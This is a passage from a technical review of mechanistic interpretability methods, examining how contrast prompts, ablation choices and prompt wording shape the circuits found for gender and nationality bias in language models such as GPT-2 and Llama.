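For example, either cue alone might be enough to bring the logit difference to 4 on pro-stereotypical items. Both circuits would then have a faithfulness of 100% instead of 50%, and removing either from the full model would change nothing, so each researcher could believe they had found the complete mechanism. Counter-stereotypical items would still expose the stereotype-only circuit, because it would favor the wrong pronoun.

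Results are harder to interpret when a model uses the stereotype only if it can't find a pronoun in the context. The full model would score 2 on both kinds of item, because the context is always there. But to test the stereotype-only circuit, the researcher has to ablate everything else, including the context. This activates the fallback, so the circuit scores 2 on one kind of item and −2 on the other. The result shows that these components can apply the stereotype, even though they weren't doing so in the intact model.

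A researcher can detect both problems by checking whether the separate circuits' scores add up to the full model's. Here they add up to 8 when the full model scores 4, and to 4 when it scores 2. The researcher can also remove each circuit from the otherwise intact model, as well as testing it alone. Removing the fallback would have no effect, which would show that the model wasn't using it on these prompts.

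### How many explanations can fit

Experiments on tiny networks suggest that this kind of ambiguity is common. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input, and each could be read as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also intervened on neurons to test whether any behaved like the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms, and both algorithms fitted perfectly.

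More data couldn't have settled which XOR algorithm was right, because both give the same answer on every possible input. The pronoun case is easier to settle because the context and the stereotype imply different pronouns on some inputs, and the researcher only has to include those inputs in the prompt set.

It is less clear how far the toy results carry over to language models. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. But networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, and language models learn many tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found alternative circuits in real models more often when the model was uncertain than when it was confident. GPT-2 small's preference for the stereotyped pronoun is weak, so alternative circuits may be common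 for the gender prompts, though this is an inference from separate studies.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether having several explanations matters. The choice between context and stereotype matters even on a pragmatic view, under which an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behavior and helps people control it. Removing the stereotype-only circuit from the invented model changes its scores from 4 and 0 to 2 and 2, so it gets every item right. If someone trying to reduce bias removed the context-only circuit instead, the scores would change to 2 and −2, and the model would get every counter-stereotypical item wrong.

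### Objections to the argument

Patching is a causal method, so unlike a purely observational study, it can establish that a component affects the output. But it can't separate two properties that always change together in the prompts, and here the stereotype changes whenever the context changes from female to male. A drug trial has the same problem if every treated patient gets a pill containing two drugs. The trial can show that the pill works, but not which drug is responsible.

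*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that ablating a circuit supports a claim about how that ablation changes behavior on the tested prompts, but doesn't yet show that the circuit is the unique mechanism. Hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish form what the paper calls an equivalence class. Its example is a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't recover either one separately. Similarly, "follows the context" and "follows the stereotype" belong to one equivalence class as long as all the items are pro-stereotypical.

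A more modest defense is that a circuit describes only the dataset on which researchers found it, so its behavior on other prompts is irrelevant. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes this idea precise. A patching score is an average over a particular distribution of inputs and a particular distribution of interventions, and changing either one changes the claim. On this reading, researchers can safely say that a circuit recovers 85% of the logit difference on a given set of prompts. But the names they give their tasks and circuits can imply broader claims. A reader who sees the label "Gendered Coreference" in *Beyond Patching* would expect the circuit to work when the nurse is a man. If the label isn't meant to imply that, a narrower one would be more accurate.

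Researchers can also test such predictions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it had to ignore that occurrence and answer from a table memorized in training. The two rules resemble the choice between answering from context and answering from a stereotype. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of them, ablations showed that copying relied on attention heads and recalling the memorized answers relied on MLPs.

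The researchers then searched for circuits in these six models without using that knowledge. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's test prompts. But the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. Their benefit on the other rule was −0.056 times their benefit on the rule they were found for, where 1 would mean they helped equally with both. Circuit discovery can therefore separate a contextual route from a memorized one, at least in small models that are known to keep them apart. Large language models may not keep the two as separate.

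Comparing lists of edges can't replace this kind of test. When Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits that copy common and rare tokens, some pairs of circuits shared only about 37% of their combined edges. Yet the edges specific to one frequency range helped copy tokens in the other ranges almost as much as tokens in their own. But circuits that look different don't always do the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis instead of the prompts and found that its circuits were not interchangeable.

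Finally, getting counter-stereotypical items right doesn't show that a model has the operation. Such a model can't be relying on the stereotype alone, but it might be repeating the last pronoun. Even if the model has the operation, that doesn't establish what the circuit computes. Suppose the context in the invented example adds 3 instead of 2. The model now scores 5 on pro-stereotypical items and 1 on counter-stereotypical ones, so it answers everything correctly, but the stereotype still supplies two fifths of its score on the pro-stereotypical items. A circuit found on those items could include the components that carry the stereotype, and a researcher might describe them as part of the operation. Getting counter-stereotypical items wrong doesn't show that a model lacks the operation, either. The original model gets none of them right, although it uses the context on every one.

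### Causal abstraction as a standard of proof

To show that a circuit carries out an operation, researchers need to compare the internal steps of the two as well as their answers. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a comparison succeeds. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, match each variable in a simple algorithm to a part of the network. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree.

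One example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". The researcher then replaces the result for the first pair with the one from another input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where that pair doesn't match. Now neither pair counts as a match, so the algorithm's answer becomes "true". If the network works the same way, swapping in the other input's activations for the neurons assigned to the first pair should also change its answer to "true".

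This swap is an interchange intervention. The input the model is processing is the base, and the input that supplies the new value is the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the algorithm and the network agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that activation patching can serve as an interchange intervention. In an interchange intervention, however, the researcher states in advance what the algorithm predicts for each swap.

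The choice of source matters as much here as the choice of contrast prompt does in ordinary patching. Take "The nurse finished her shift and said that" as the base. One candidate algorithm stores the gender of the earlier pronoun, and the other stores the gender associated with the job. If the source is "The mechanic finished his shift and said that", both algorithms predict that the answer will change to "he". A network that changes its answer matches both, and both could reach 100% accuracy on a dataset of such pairs. If the source is "The nurse finished his shift and said that", the first algorithm predicts "he" and the second still predicts "she", so the network can match only one. Geiger and colleagues point out that when the base and source are the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy and does not test the steps in between.

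Good sources are necessary but not sufficient, because researchers also have to decide how to match the algorithm's variables to the network. A variable may correspond to a pattern across many neurons, and a function called the alignment map translates between the two. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this function can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for indirect object identification with 100% accuracy. These models had learned nothing, so the match can't have reflected a real mechanism.

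Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, but this assumes that models store information linearly, which isn't always true. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect match becomes simpler as a model is trained. A match through a simple map is therefore better evidence than a match through a complex one, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide when a map is too complex.

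## How the contrast prompt decides what is found

Activation patching only finds components that respond to a difference between two prompts, so the choice of contrast prompt determines which question the experiment can answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language. Using "The Louvre is in" as the contrast instead finds the parts that process the landmark and recall its location. Patching between a prompt for the Colosseum's city and one for its country can find the parts that determine which fact to recall.

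The main contrast prompts for "The nurse said that" replace "nurse" with "man" or "woman", with a job that has no strong gender association, or with a nonsense word. These contrasts measure different things, though all of them look like reasonable ways to study gender bias.

### Replacements for "nurse"

The usual replacement for "nurse" is "man", which removes the stereotype attached to "nurse" but also adds the factual gender of "man", whereas a neutral job only removes the stereotype. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) tried "xyz" and "broadcaster" as replacements for jobs, and chose "broadcaster" because the models' predictions for it were the most gender-neutral.

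An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose "nurse" adds 2 to the logit difference (the score of "she" minus the score of "he"), "woman" adds 4, and a neutral job adds 0. "Mechanic" subtracts 2 and "man" subtracts 4. Patching then has the following gaps to explain:

| Replacement for "nurse" | Gap | What the gap contains |
|---|---|---|
| "man" | 6 | 2 from the stereotype of "nurse", 4 from factual gender |
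| "woman" | −2 | The stereotype of "nurse" minus the factual gender of "woman" |
| "mechanic" | 4 | 2 from the stereotype of each job |
| A neutral job | 2 | The stereotype of "nurse" |
| "xyz" | Unknown | The stereotype of "nurse" and the model's reaction to a strange word |

With "man" as the contrast, two thirds of what the experiment measures is factual gender. The share may be larger in practice. On Hanna and colleagues' gender-bias task, GPT-2 small's average logit difference falls from 0.88 on the original prompts to −3.22 on the contrast prompts, a drop of 4.10. The balance of male and female jobs should cancel out any general preference for "he", so if the contributions are additive, factual gender accounts for 3.22 of that drop, or 79%.

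The choice of contrast prompt affects which components a search selects. Suppose one component encodes factual gender and adds 0 to the logit difference for "nurse" and −4 for "man". Another encodes the stereotype and adds 2 for "nurse" and 0 for "man". With "man" as the contrast, the factual component scores higher, 4 against 2. A circuit containing only this component has a logit difference of 0, on a scale from −4 to 2, so its faithfulness is 67%. Yet the component contributes nothing to the model's preference for "she" after "nurse". With a neutral job as the contrast, its score would be 0.

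Even with a neutral job as the contrast, a researcher could mistake the model's general route from a subject's gender to a pronoun for a bias circuit. The model might use a single route for both factual and stereotypical gender. The neutral contrast would find this route because it carries the stereotype of "nurse", but wouldn't show that it also handles "man" and "woman". This is a realistic possibility, since Veloso and Schütze found that circuits for stereotypes and for factual gender overlap heavily.

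Researchers may therefore name a circuit after an operation when it encodes a stereotype, or after a bias when it performs an ordinary operation.

Replacing "nurse" with a nonsense word such as "xyz" makes the result harder to interpret, because it removes the gender association but also the information that the subject is a person with a job. Some of that information raises "she" and "he" equally and cancels out of the logit difference, but the rest may not. The model may also process a rare word unusually. If it gives one pronoun, perhaps "he", a higher logit by default, the measured effect of "nurse" would include that difference. Neutral jobs carry a milder form of this risk, because a job that is neutral in one model may not be neutral in another. Researchers can check whether a contrast prompt is neutral by measuring the model's logit difference on it.

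### The ablation is part of the task

Ablation involves the same choice, because the value that replaces a component's output serves as the contrast. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argued that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. In its example, indirect object identification, zero ablation removes everything a component outputs, including information that is the same in every prompt. The circuit then has to include the parts of the model that determine that a name should come next. Replacing the output with its average over similar sentences preserves this information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

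The paper demonstrates the problem on a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program rather than trained, so they knew its algorithm in advance. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries positional information that the model needs. This information doesn't depend on the text, so replacing it with the value from another prompt has no effect, and the edge appears useless. Setting the value to zero destroys the information, which shows that the edge is essential.

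*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* counted this edge as part of the correct circuit. But the three search methods it tested, which replace activations with values from other prompts or estimate the effect of doing so, seemed to make mistakes. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement and scored edges directly, all three methods found it perfectly.

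The choice of ablation also changed the score of the best-known circuit, the one for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues obtained a score of 87% by ablating the outputs of whole heads. Ablating individual edges at the positions named in the circuit, which matches their hypothesis most closely, gave a median well over 100%.

Pronoun prompts raise similar issues. In the Professions dataset, the job is always the second word, so an attention head might find it by position. Replacing "nurse" with "man" leaves the position unchanged, so patching would miss the components that supply positional information. An average over the whole dataset could also act more like a mildly male job than a neutral one, because most of the dataset's words count as male.

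### A circuit from sentences about two people

A WinoBias sentence mentions two people by occupation, so researchers have even more contrasts to choose from. Haklay and colleagues built prompts from 33 pairs of WinoBias templates and 32 occupations to study Llama-3-8B. One example is "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by "The pronoun she refers to the". The correct answer is "doctor", because a person with too many apples has a reason to give some away, but the stereotype points to "nurse".

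The two templates in a pair start the same way and end differently. If the example ends in "because she might like them", the correct answer becomes "nurse". Each template also yields four types of item, because the item can be pro- or counter-stereotypical and the pronoun can be "she" or "he". Haklay and colleagues kept items separate according to whether the correct occupation comes first or second in the sentence, which gave them eight sets. The table shows how often the model chose each occupation:

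| Type of item | Pronoun | Correct answer first: correct | Correct answer first: other occupation | Correct answer second: correct | Correct answer second: other occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-stereotypical | she | 34.5% | 64.8% | 29.2% | 69.5% |
| Counter-stereotypical | he | 51.9% | 47.4% | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| Pro-stereotypical | she | 81.6% | 17.0% | 75.9% | 23.2% |
| Pro-stereotypical | he | 79.2% | 19.3% | 61.7% | 37.8% |

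On counter-stereotypical items, the incorrect occupation is the biased answer. Averaged over the sets, Llama-3-8B was right on about 75% of pro-stereotypical items and 38% of counter-stereotypical ones. A model that always followed the stereotype would score 100% and 0%, while one that ignored it would do about equally well on both. Llama-3-8B is in between, so it appears to use both the context and the stereotype. It was also more accurate in all four rows when the correct occupation came first, which suggests that word order matters.

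Small changes to the example would separate these influences in different ways:

| Change to the doctor-and-nurse sentence | Answer from the context | Answer from the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| None | doctor | nurse |
| "he" instead of "she" | doctor | doctor |
| "might like them" instead of "had too many of them" | nurse | nurse |
| Both changes | nurse | doctor |

Researchers would find components that carry the stereotype if they changed only the pronoun, components that use the context if they changed only the ending, and a mixture if they changed both.

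Haklay and colleagues replaced ablated activations with averages over 16 examples that covered all four item types, rather than patching from one type to another. They argued that patching with a single contrast would isolate only a part of the pronoun circuit that is specific to bias, and that averages were more likely to recover the full circuit for resolving pronouns. The argument is sensible, but they didn't test it by comparing the averages with single contrasts.

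Haklay and colleagues searched for circuits on counter-stereotypical items with "she", using only those where the model gave the biased answer. They used 500 examples to find the circuits and another 500 to test them. Their method scores each edge separately in different parts of the sentence, because an edge can push towards one answer at one position and towards the other elsewhere, and adding up its scores could make it look unimportant. The full graph counts each edge once per position, and they report that it has on average about 33.8 million edges when the correct answer comes first and 33.0 million when it comes second.

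Haklay and colleagues report faithfulness as curves over circuits with thousands to millions of edges, rather than as a score for one final circuit. They measured it in two ways. "Hard" faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same top answer. This measure reached high values with far fewer edges when the method distinguished positions than when it didn't. "Soft" faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, with no baseline subtracted. The full model gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one on all these prompts, so a negative value means that the circuit gives the right answer the higher logit.

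Soft faithfulness initially dropped below zero as the circuits grew, whether the correct answer came first or second. Near the lowest point, the circuits often gave the correct answer, even though the full model had got every one of these prompts wrong. Larger circuits returned to the biased answer. The search on examples of bias had therefore first picked up components that, on balance, favored the correct answer.

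Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components influence both answers, but they didn't analyze individual components. Their selection rule may also contribute. Like Hanna and colleagues' rule, it ranks edges by absolute score, so it can pick edges that push towards the correct answer.

These tests don't show whether the small circuits work out whom "she" refers to or favor male-stereotyped occupations regardless of the context. The pronoun is always "she" and the correct answer is always the stereotypically male occupation, so either kind of circuit would look correct. The circuits can't just be choosing the first person mentioned, because the same pattern appeared when the correct answer came second. Testing them on pro-stereotypical items with "she", where the correct answer is the stereotypically female occupation, would show which of the two explanations is right.

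### Attempts to depend less on the contrast

One partial remedy is to patch each pair of prompts in both directions. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, extends Haklay and colleagues' method to do this. Scores from the two directions can cancel when added. For example, patching from a mechanic prompt into a nurse prompt pushes the model towards "he", and patching the other way pushes it towards "she". The extended method corrects for the direction before adding the scores. This keeps the scores of important edges from cancelling out, but the search still finds only components that respond to the difference between a nurse and a mechanic.

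*Beyond Patching* goes further and searches for circuits without any contrast prompts. Its method has three steps:

1. Reword each prompt several times and calculate how the loss would respond to small changes in the model's weights. Average the results over the rewordings.
2. Within each layer, find the main patterns that these averages share across the prompts of a task.
3. Rank attention heads and parts of MLPs by how much they contribute to the shared patterns.

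Across twelve tasks on two small models, the method roughly matched or outperformed edge attribution patching. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the method's top ten heads were all ones that Wang and colleagues had identified.

*Beyond Patching* still tests its rankings by replacing activations with those from contrast prompts. Its method is also no better at telling a stereotype from an operation. The method is designed to find whatever stays consistent across rewordings, and because the rewordings never remove the job, the job's association with "she" is as consistent as an operation would be.

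A more practical approach is to run the same search with several contrasts and compare the results. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, could make this easier. It includes thirteen search algorithms, six diagnostics and matched baselines, and accepts researchers' own datasets, but researchers still have to choose the contrasts.

### Matching the contrast to the question

The best contrast changes the property that the researcher wants to study and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. For the examples above, this suggests the following choices:

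| Research question | Original prompt | Contrast prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How does the stereotype of "nurse" affect the next pronoun? | "The nurse said that" | The same sentence with a job that the model treats as neutral |
| How does factual gender affect the next pronoun? | "The woman said that" | "The man said that" |
| How does the model use an earlier pronoun? | "The nurse finished his shift and said that" | "The nurse finished her shift and said that" |
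| How does the model use context to decide whom "she" refers to? | The doctor-and-nurse sentence ending in "had too many of them" | The same sentence ending in "might like them" |
| How does the stereotype affect that decision? | The doctor-and-nurse sentence with "she" | The same sentence with "he" |

The two endings differ in length, so the tokens after them no longer line up. Researchers could correct this by writing new endings with equal numbers of tokens.

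None of these contrasts can show why the model predicts a pronoun at all, because both prompts in each of the first three rows make a pronoun likely. To study that, a researcher would need a contrast prompt after which a pronoun is unlikely, and a metric other than the logit difference between "she" and "he".

The contrasts in the table are narrow. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploration because they help researchers work out what each component responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. For a circuit that supposedly resolves pronouns, the prompts would vary the occupations, their order, the pronoun and the ending. The researcher would then replace the activations of all components outside the circuit and check whether the model still behaves as before.

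## How much circuits change with wording alone

Circuits change when researchers reword their prompts or draw a new sample of them. A difference between the circuits for pro-stereotypical and counter-stereotypical prompts therefore suggests that the model processes the two differently only if it is larger than this background variation. Suppose a researcher finds one circuit on pro-stereotypical prompts, such as "The nurse finished her shift and said that", and another on counter-stereotypical prompts with "his" in place of "her", and the two circuits share only some of their edges. Two searches on different samples of pro-stereotypical prompts might produce circuits that overlap just as little.

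Several recent studies have measured the background variation, mostly on tasks unrelated to gender. They usually measure overlap (the Jaccard index), the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of equal size have an overlap of 0.5, each shares two thirds of its edges with the other.

### Drawing a new sample of prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate that varies with the data, like the result of a poll. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of years with a later year.

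To measure sampling noise, they bootstrapped the original dataset 100 times, drawing prompts at random with repeats allowed and rerunning the whole search on each new dataset. They also tried new prompts from each task's generator, and paraphrases.

| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.30 |
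| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Oddly, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample leaves out more than a third of the original prompts on average, so it contains less information. The rows also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

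The effects of individual edges already vary between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of every edge for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by actually patching each one. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its average. With the faster estimates from edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

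The circuits also changed with the amount of random noise added to the word embeddings to create contrast prompts. Different search settings sometimes produced almost entirely different circuits. However, the circuits in that comparison had only 3 to 33 edges, and those for indirect object identification disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that reproduce the model's behavior well may be more stable.

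Some of the noise comes from the scoring method, and better scoring can reduce it. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's message by the average slope over the steps between the two prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP, which multiplies each slope by the change in the message during that step:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} g(x_k)\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

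Here $x_0$ is the contrast prompt, $x_m$ is the original prompt, $a_k$ is the message at blend $k$, and $g(x_k)$ is the slope there. Suppose there are two steps. The message stays at 0 during the first, where the slope is 1, and rises to 3 during the second, where the slope is 0. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. CEAP gives it 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0, which makes more sense because the message changed only where the result no longer depended on it.

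Wu and colleagues compared the methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, using models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

### Rewording the prompts

By 2024, researchers had begun testing circuits on changed prompts, with mixed results for the best-known one, the indirect object circuit. Nainani and colleagues added a sentence to its prompts so that both names occurred twice, as in "... Mary was happy. John gave a drink to". The circuit they found on these prompts had all the heads of the original and a 92% overlap in edges. When the prompts included a third "Mary", the edge overlap was 85%.

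The original circuit didn't behave like the model on the new prompts, despite this apparent stability. The model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12 with two Marys and 1.23 with three, while the circuit's was 2.72 and 3.17, so its faithfulness was 129% and 259%. Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation, which cut the paths that would have carried information about the repeated "Mary" to the circuit's heads. The heads could therefore detect only the repeated "John", and the circuit kept producing the right answer.

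uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which three published circuits performed worst. For each circuit, they paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 contrast prompts and compared the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical. For the indirect object circuit it averaged 5.2 and reached 14.6. In the worst case, Sean gives a basketball to someone, the model predicts "Tiffany" and the circuit predicts "them". The circuit for completing year ranges did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

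uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the indirect object circuit often failed on romantic gifts. Six of its ten worst cases involve a kiss or a necklace. Their list also shows a pattern of gender. In all ten cases a man gives something to a woman, and the names in the contrast prompts are all ones usually given to men. Gender plays no part in the task's intended operation, but components outside the circuit may still use the gender of the names. Ten cases, several of them near duplicates, are too few to establish this.

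Wu and colleagues found that wording had a much stronger effect. They took 1,000 prompts from various templates for the same task and found a separate circuit for each. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Templates also affected the circuits for the other two tasks and the circuits in a second small model, Pythia-160M.

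These results seem to conflict with the average overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. But that average leaves out subject-verb agreement, where Wu and colleagues found the clearest split. Méloux and colleagues also averaged edge scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. In the abstract of the conference version of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, they call finding one impossible. The experiments support the weaker wording, since they cover a limited set of templates for a few simple tasks. Reusing a circuit across prompts is still risky in practice. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and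 the model moved towards singular verbs.

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result without patching. Their method, ACC++, explains why an attention head attends to a particular word by looking for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would push the attention below a threshold. It then does the same for the heads that sent those signals, working backwards from the model's answer.

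They applied ACC++ to 3,000 indirect object prompts, made from 15 wordings, two name orders and 100 examples of each combination. They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model got right and grouped similar circuits together. None of the three models had a single circuit for the task:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits split mainly by whether the name that occurs twice comes first or second.
- In Pythia-160M, which is about the same size, they split mainly by wording.
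- In Gemma-2 2B, neither factor explained much, and circuits for the same wording were hardly more alike than circuits in general.

The groups were sharpest when Franco and colleagues compared both the edges and the signals on each edge, and weaker when they compared only heads or only edges. Some of the variation may therefore come from the same heads receiving different signals, which would fit with Nainani and colleagues' finding that heads were completely reused. The conference version, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), similarly reports that models reuse components across languages, but that the signals are often specific to a language.

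### Several circuits for the same prompts

Circuits can differ even when the wording stays the same. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Each circuit had to work with the rest of the model set to zero. On indirect object identification, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On a gender agreement task, two circuits with accuracies of 96.0% and 95.3% had an overlap of 6.2%.

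Even without the penalty, twenty searches on the indirect object task that differed only in their random starting points found circuits with just 20 edges in common, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one circuit. With edge attribution patching, changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuit.

Chen and colleagues argue that a task has no unique circuit and that the alternatives are all active in the normal model. Their experiments support the claim that there are many circuits better than the claim that all of them are active. A search that rewards right answers can find a set of edges that can do the task even if the model doesn't rely on it. When Chen and colleagues ran another search method with a loss that rewarded matching the model's full output, the lowest overlap between circuits rose from 0.06 to 0.34.

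The two nearly separate circuits may also be less independent than they look. Removing the smaller one from the model leaves about 93% of the larger one's edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared edges are very important, or the rest of the model interferes.

High overlap is also hard to interpret. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of attention heads and MLPs across six tasks and five models. The circuits that two search methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, largely because they included the same MLPs. An overlap of 0.5 between two gender circuits could therefore be no higher than the overlap between circuits for any two different tasks.

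### Nationality and gender prompts

Chandna and colleagues tested how wording affects circuits for social bias in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2. They used two templates with 224 nationalities to test for nationality bias, and two with 320 professions to test for gender bias. The nationality prompts included "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so". The gender prompts included "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised".

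They scored edges with edge attribution patching. For the nationality prompts, they used "Emirati" as the neutral contrast, for which they had observed no bias. The highest-scoring edges were concentrated in certain layers, such as layers 2 to 6 in GPT-2 small.

The top edges hardly overlapped between the two nationality templates, which mean almost the same thing, but overlapped substantially between the gender templates, which describe opposite events. Sentence form may explain this better than meaning, since the gender templates have the same structure and differ in only two words. Chandna and colleagues don't report how much the top edges vary between samples from a single template, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the nationality templates is noise.

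Adding "As expected," also changed the bias itself. To classify each prompt, Chandna and colleagues took the ten most likely next words and had a sentiment model label each completed sentence as positive or negative. GPT-2 small leaned positive for 92 nationalities without the phrase and 141 with it. In GPT-2 large the number fell from 139 to 69, while in Llama-2 it stayed at 216. A circuit would be expected to change when a phrase changes the model's completions, but top edges also changed after fine-tuning on Shakespeare, even though Chandna and colleagues say this fine-tuning left the bias as it was.

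They then tried to reduce the bias by patching the top edges with activations from contrast prompts, using 400 edges in GPT-2 small, 1,000 in GPT-2 large and 3,000 in Llama-2. To check for side effects, they tested the models on CoLA, a benchmark of judging whether sentences are grammatical. The table shows the percentage changes:

| Template | GPT-2 small: bias | GPT-2 small: CoLA | GPT-2 large: bias | GPT-2 large: CoLA | Llama-2: bias | Llama-2: CoLA |
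|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Afghan people are so" | −36% | −23% | +9% | −3% | −9% | −2% |
| "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −30% | −18% | −71% | −5% | −35% | 0% |
| "… did a mistake …" | −22% | −1% | −3% | −6% | −29% | −6% |
| "… did a miracle …" | −20% | −3% | −1% | −10% | −25% | −7% |

The same procedure raised GPT-2 large's nationality bias by 9% on one template and cut it by 71% on the other, so whether it appeared to fail or to work very well depended on which template was tested.

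Chandna and colleagues attribute the losses on CoLA to components involved in both bias and other language tasks. This is plausible, but they report no comparison with patching the same number of random edges. Li and Subramani include such a control because removing any part of a model tends to do some damage. The contrast sentences for CoLA also replaced every noun with "XYZ", which could interfere with judging grammar no matter which edges were patched.

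A more basic problem is that the bias score adds up the probabilities of positive words, or of male words for gender, among the ten most likely next words, and leaves out negative and female words. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of male words from 50% to 30% and that of female words from 40% to 5%. The score would fall by 40%, even though the gap between male and female words grew from 10 to 25 percentage points. The nationality score doesn't compare nationalities with each other, so a model that gave positive words the same high probability for every nationality would get a high bias score.

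Chandna and colleagues also tested a score that subtracts the negative or female words. They chose the one-sided score because it usually changed less when they kept only the top edges. The smaller change shows that the top edges reproduce the score well, but not that the score measures bias well.

### Adding a sentence about someone else

A model's stereotypes can also depend on the surrounding text. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models to choose "he" or "she" for the gap in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The gap refers to the mechanic, whose gender is unknown. In some runs, they first added a sentence in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her car" or "his car" will be ready. That pronoun refers to the customer, so it gives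 no information about the mechanic's gender.

Without the extra sentence, the choices of four of the five models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. Adding the sentence weakened these correlations and mostly eliminated them, though Llama 3.1 8B kept a weaker correlation after sentences with a masculine pronoun. In most models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. Repeating the earlier pronoun couldn't explain the effect in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model.

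The added sentence changes more than the wording, because it contains a gendered pronoun. Unrelated sentences without pronouns shifted the answers less in every model except Llama. Kumar and colleagues studied only the models' answers, not their circuits, but their results suggest that a circuit found on a bare prompt such as "The nurse said that" may have much less influence on the pronoun in ordinary text, where other people and their pronouns are usually nearby.

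### Measuring a stereotype effect against the noise

Edge overlap is therefore a poor way to compare stereotyped and counter-stereotyped prompts. A better test is whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt still works on the other, and whether any drop in performance is larger than the noise.

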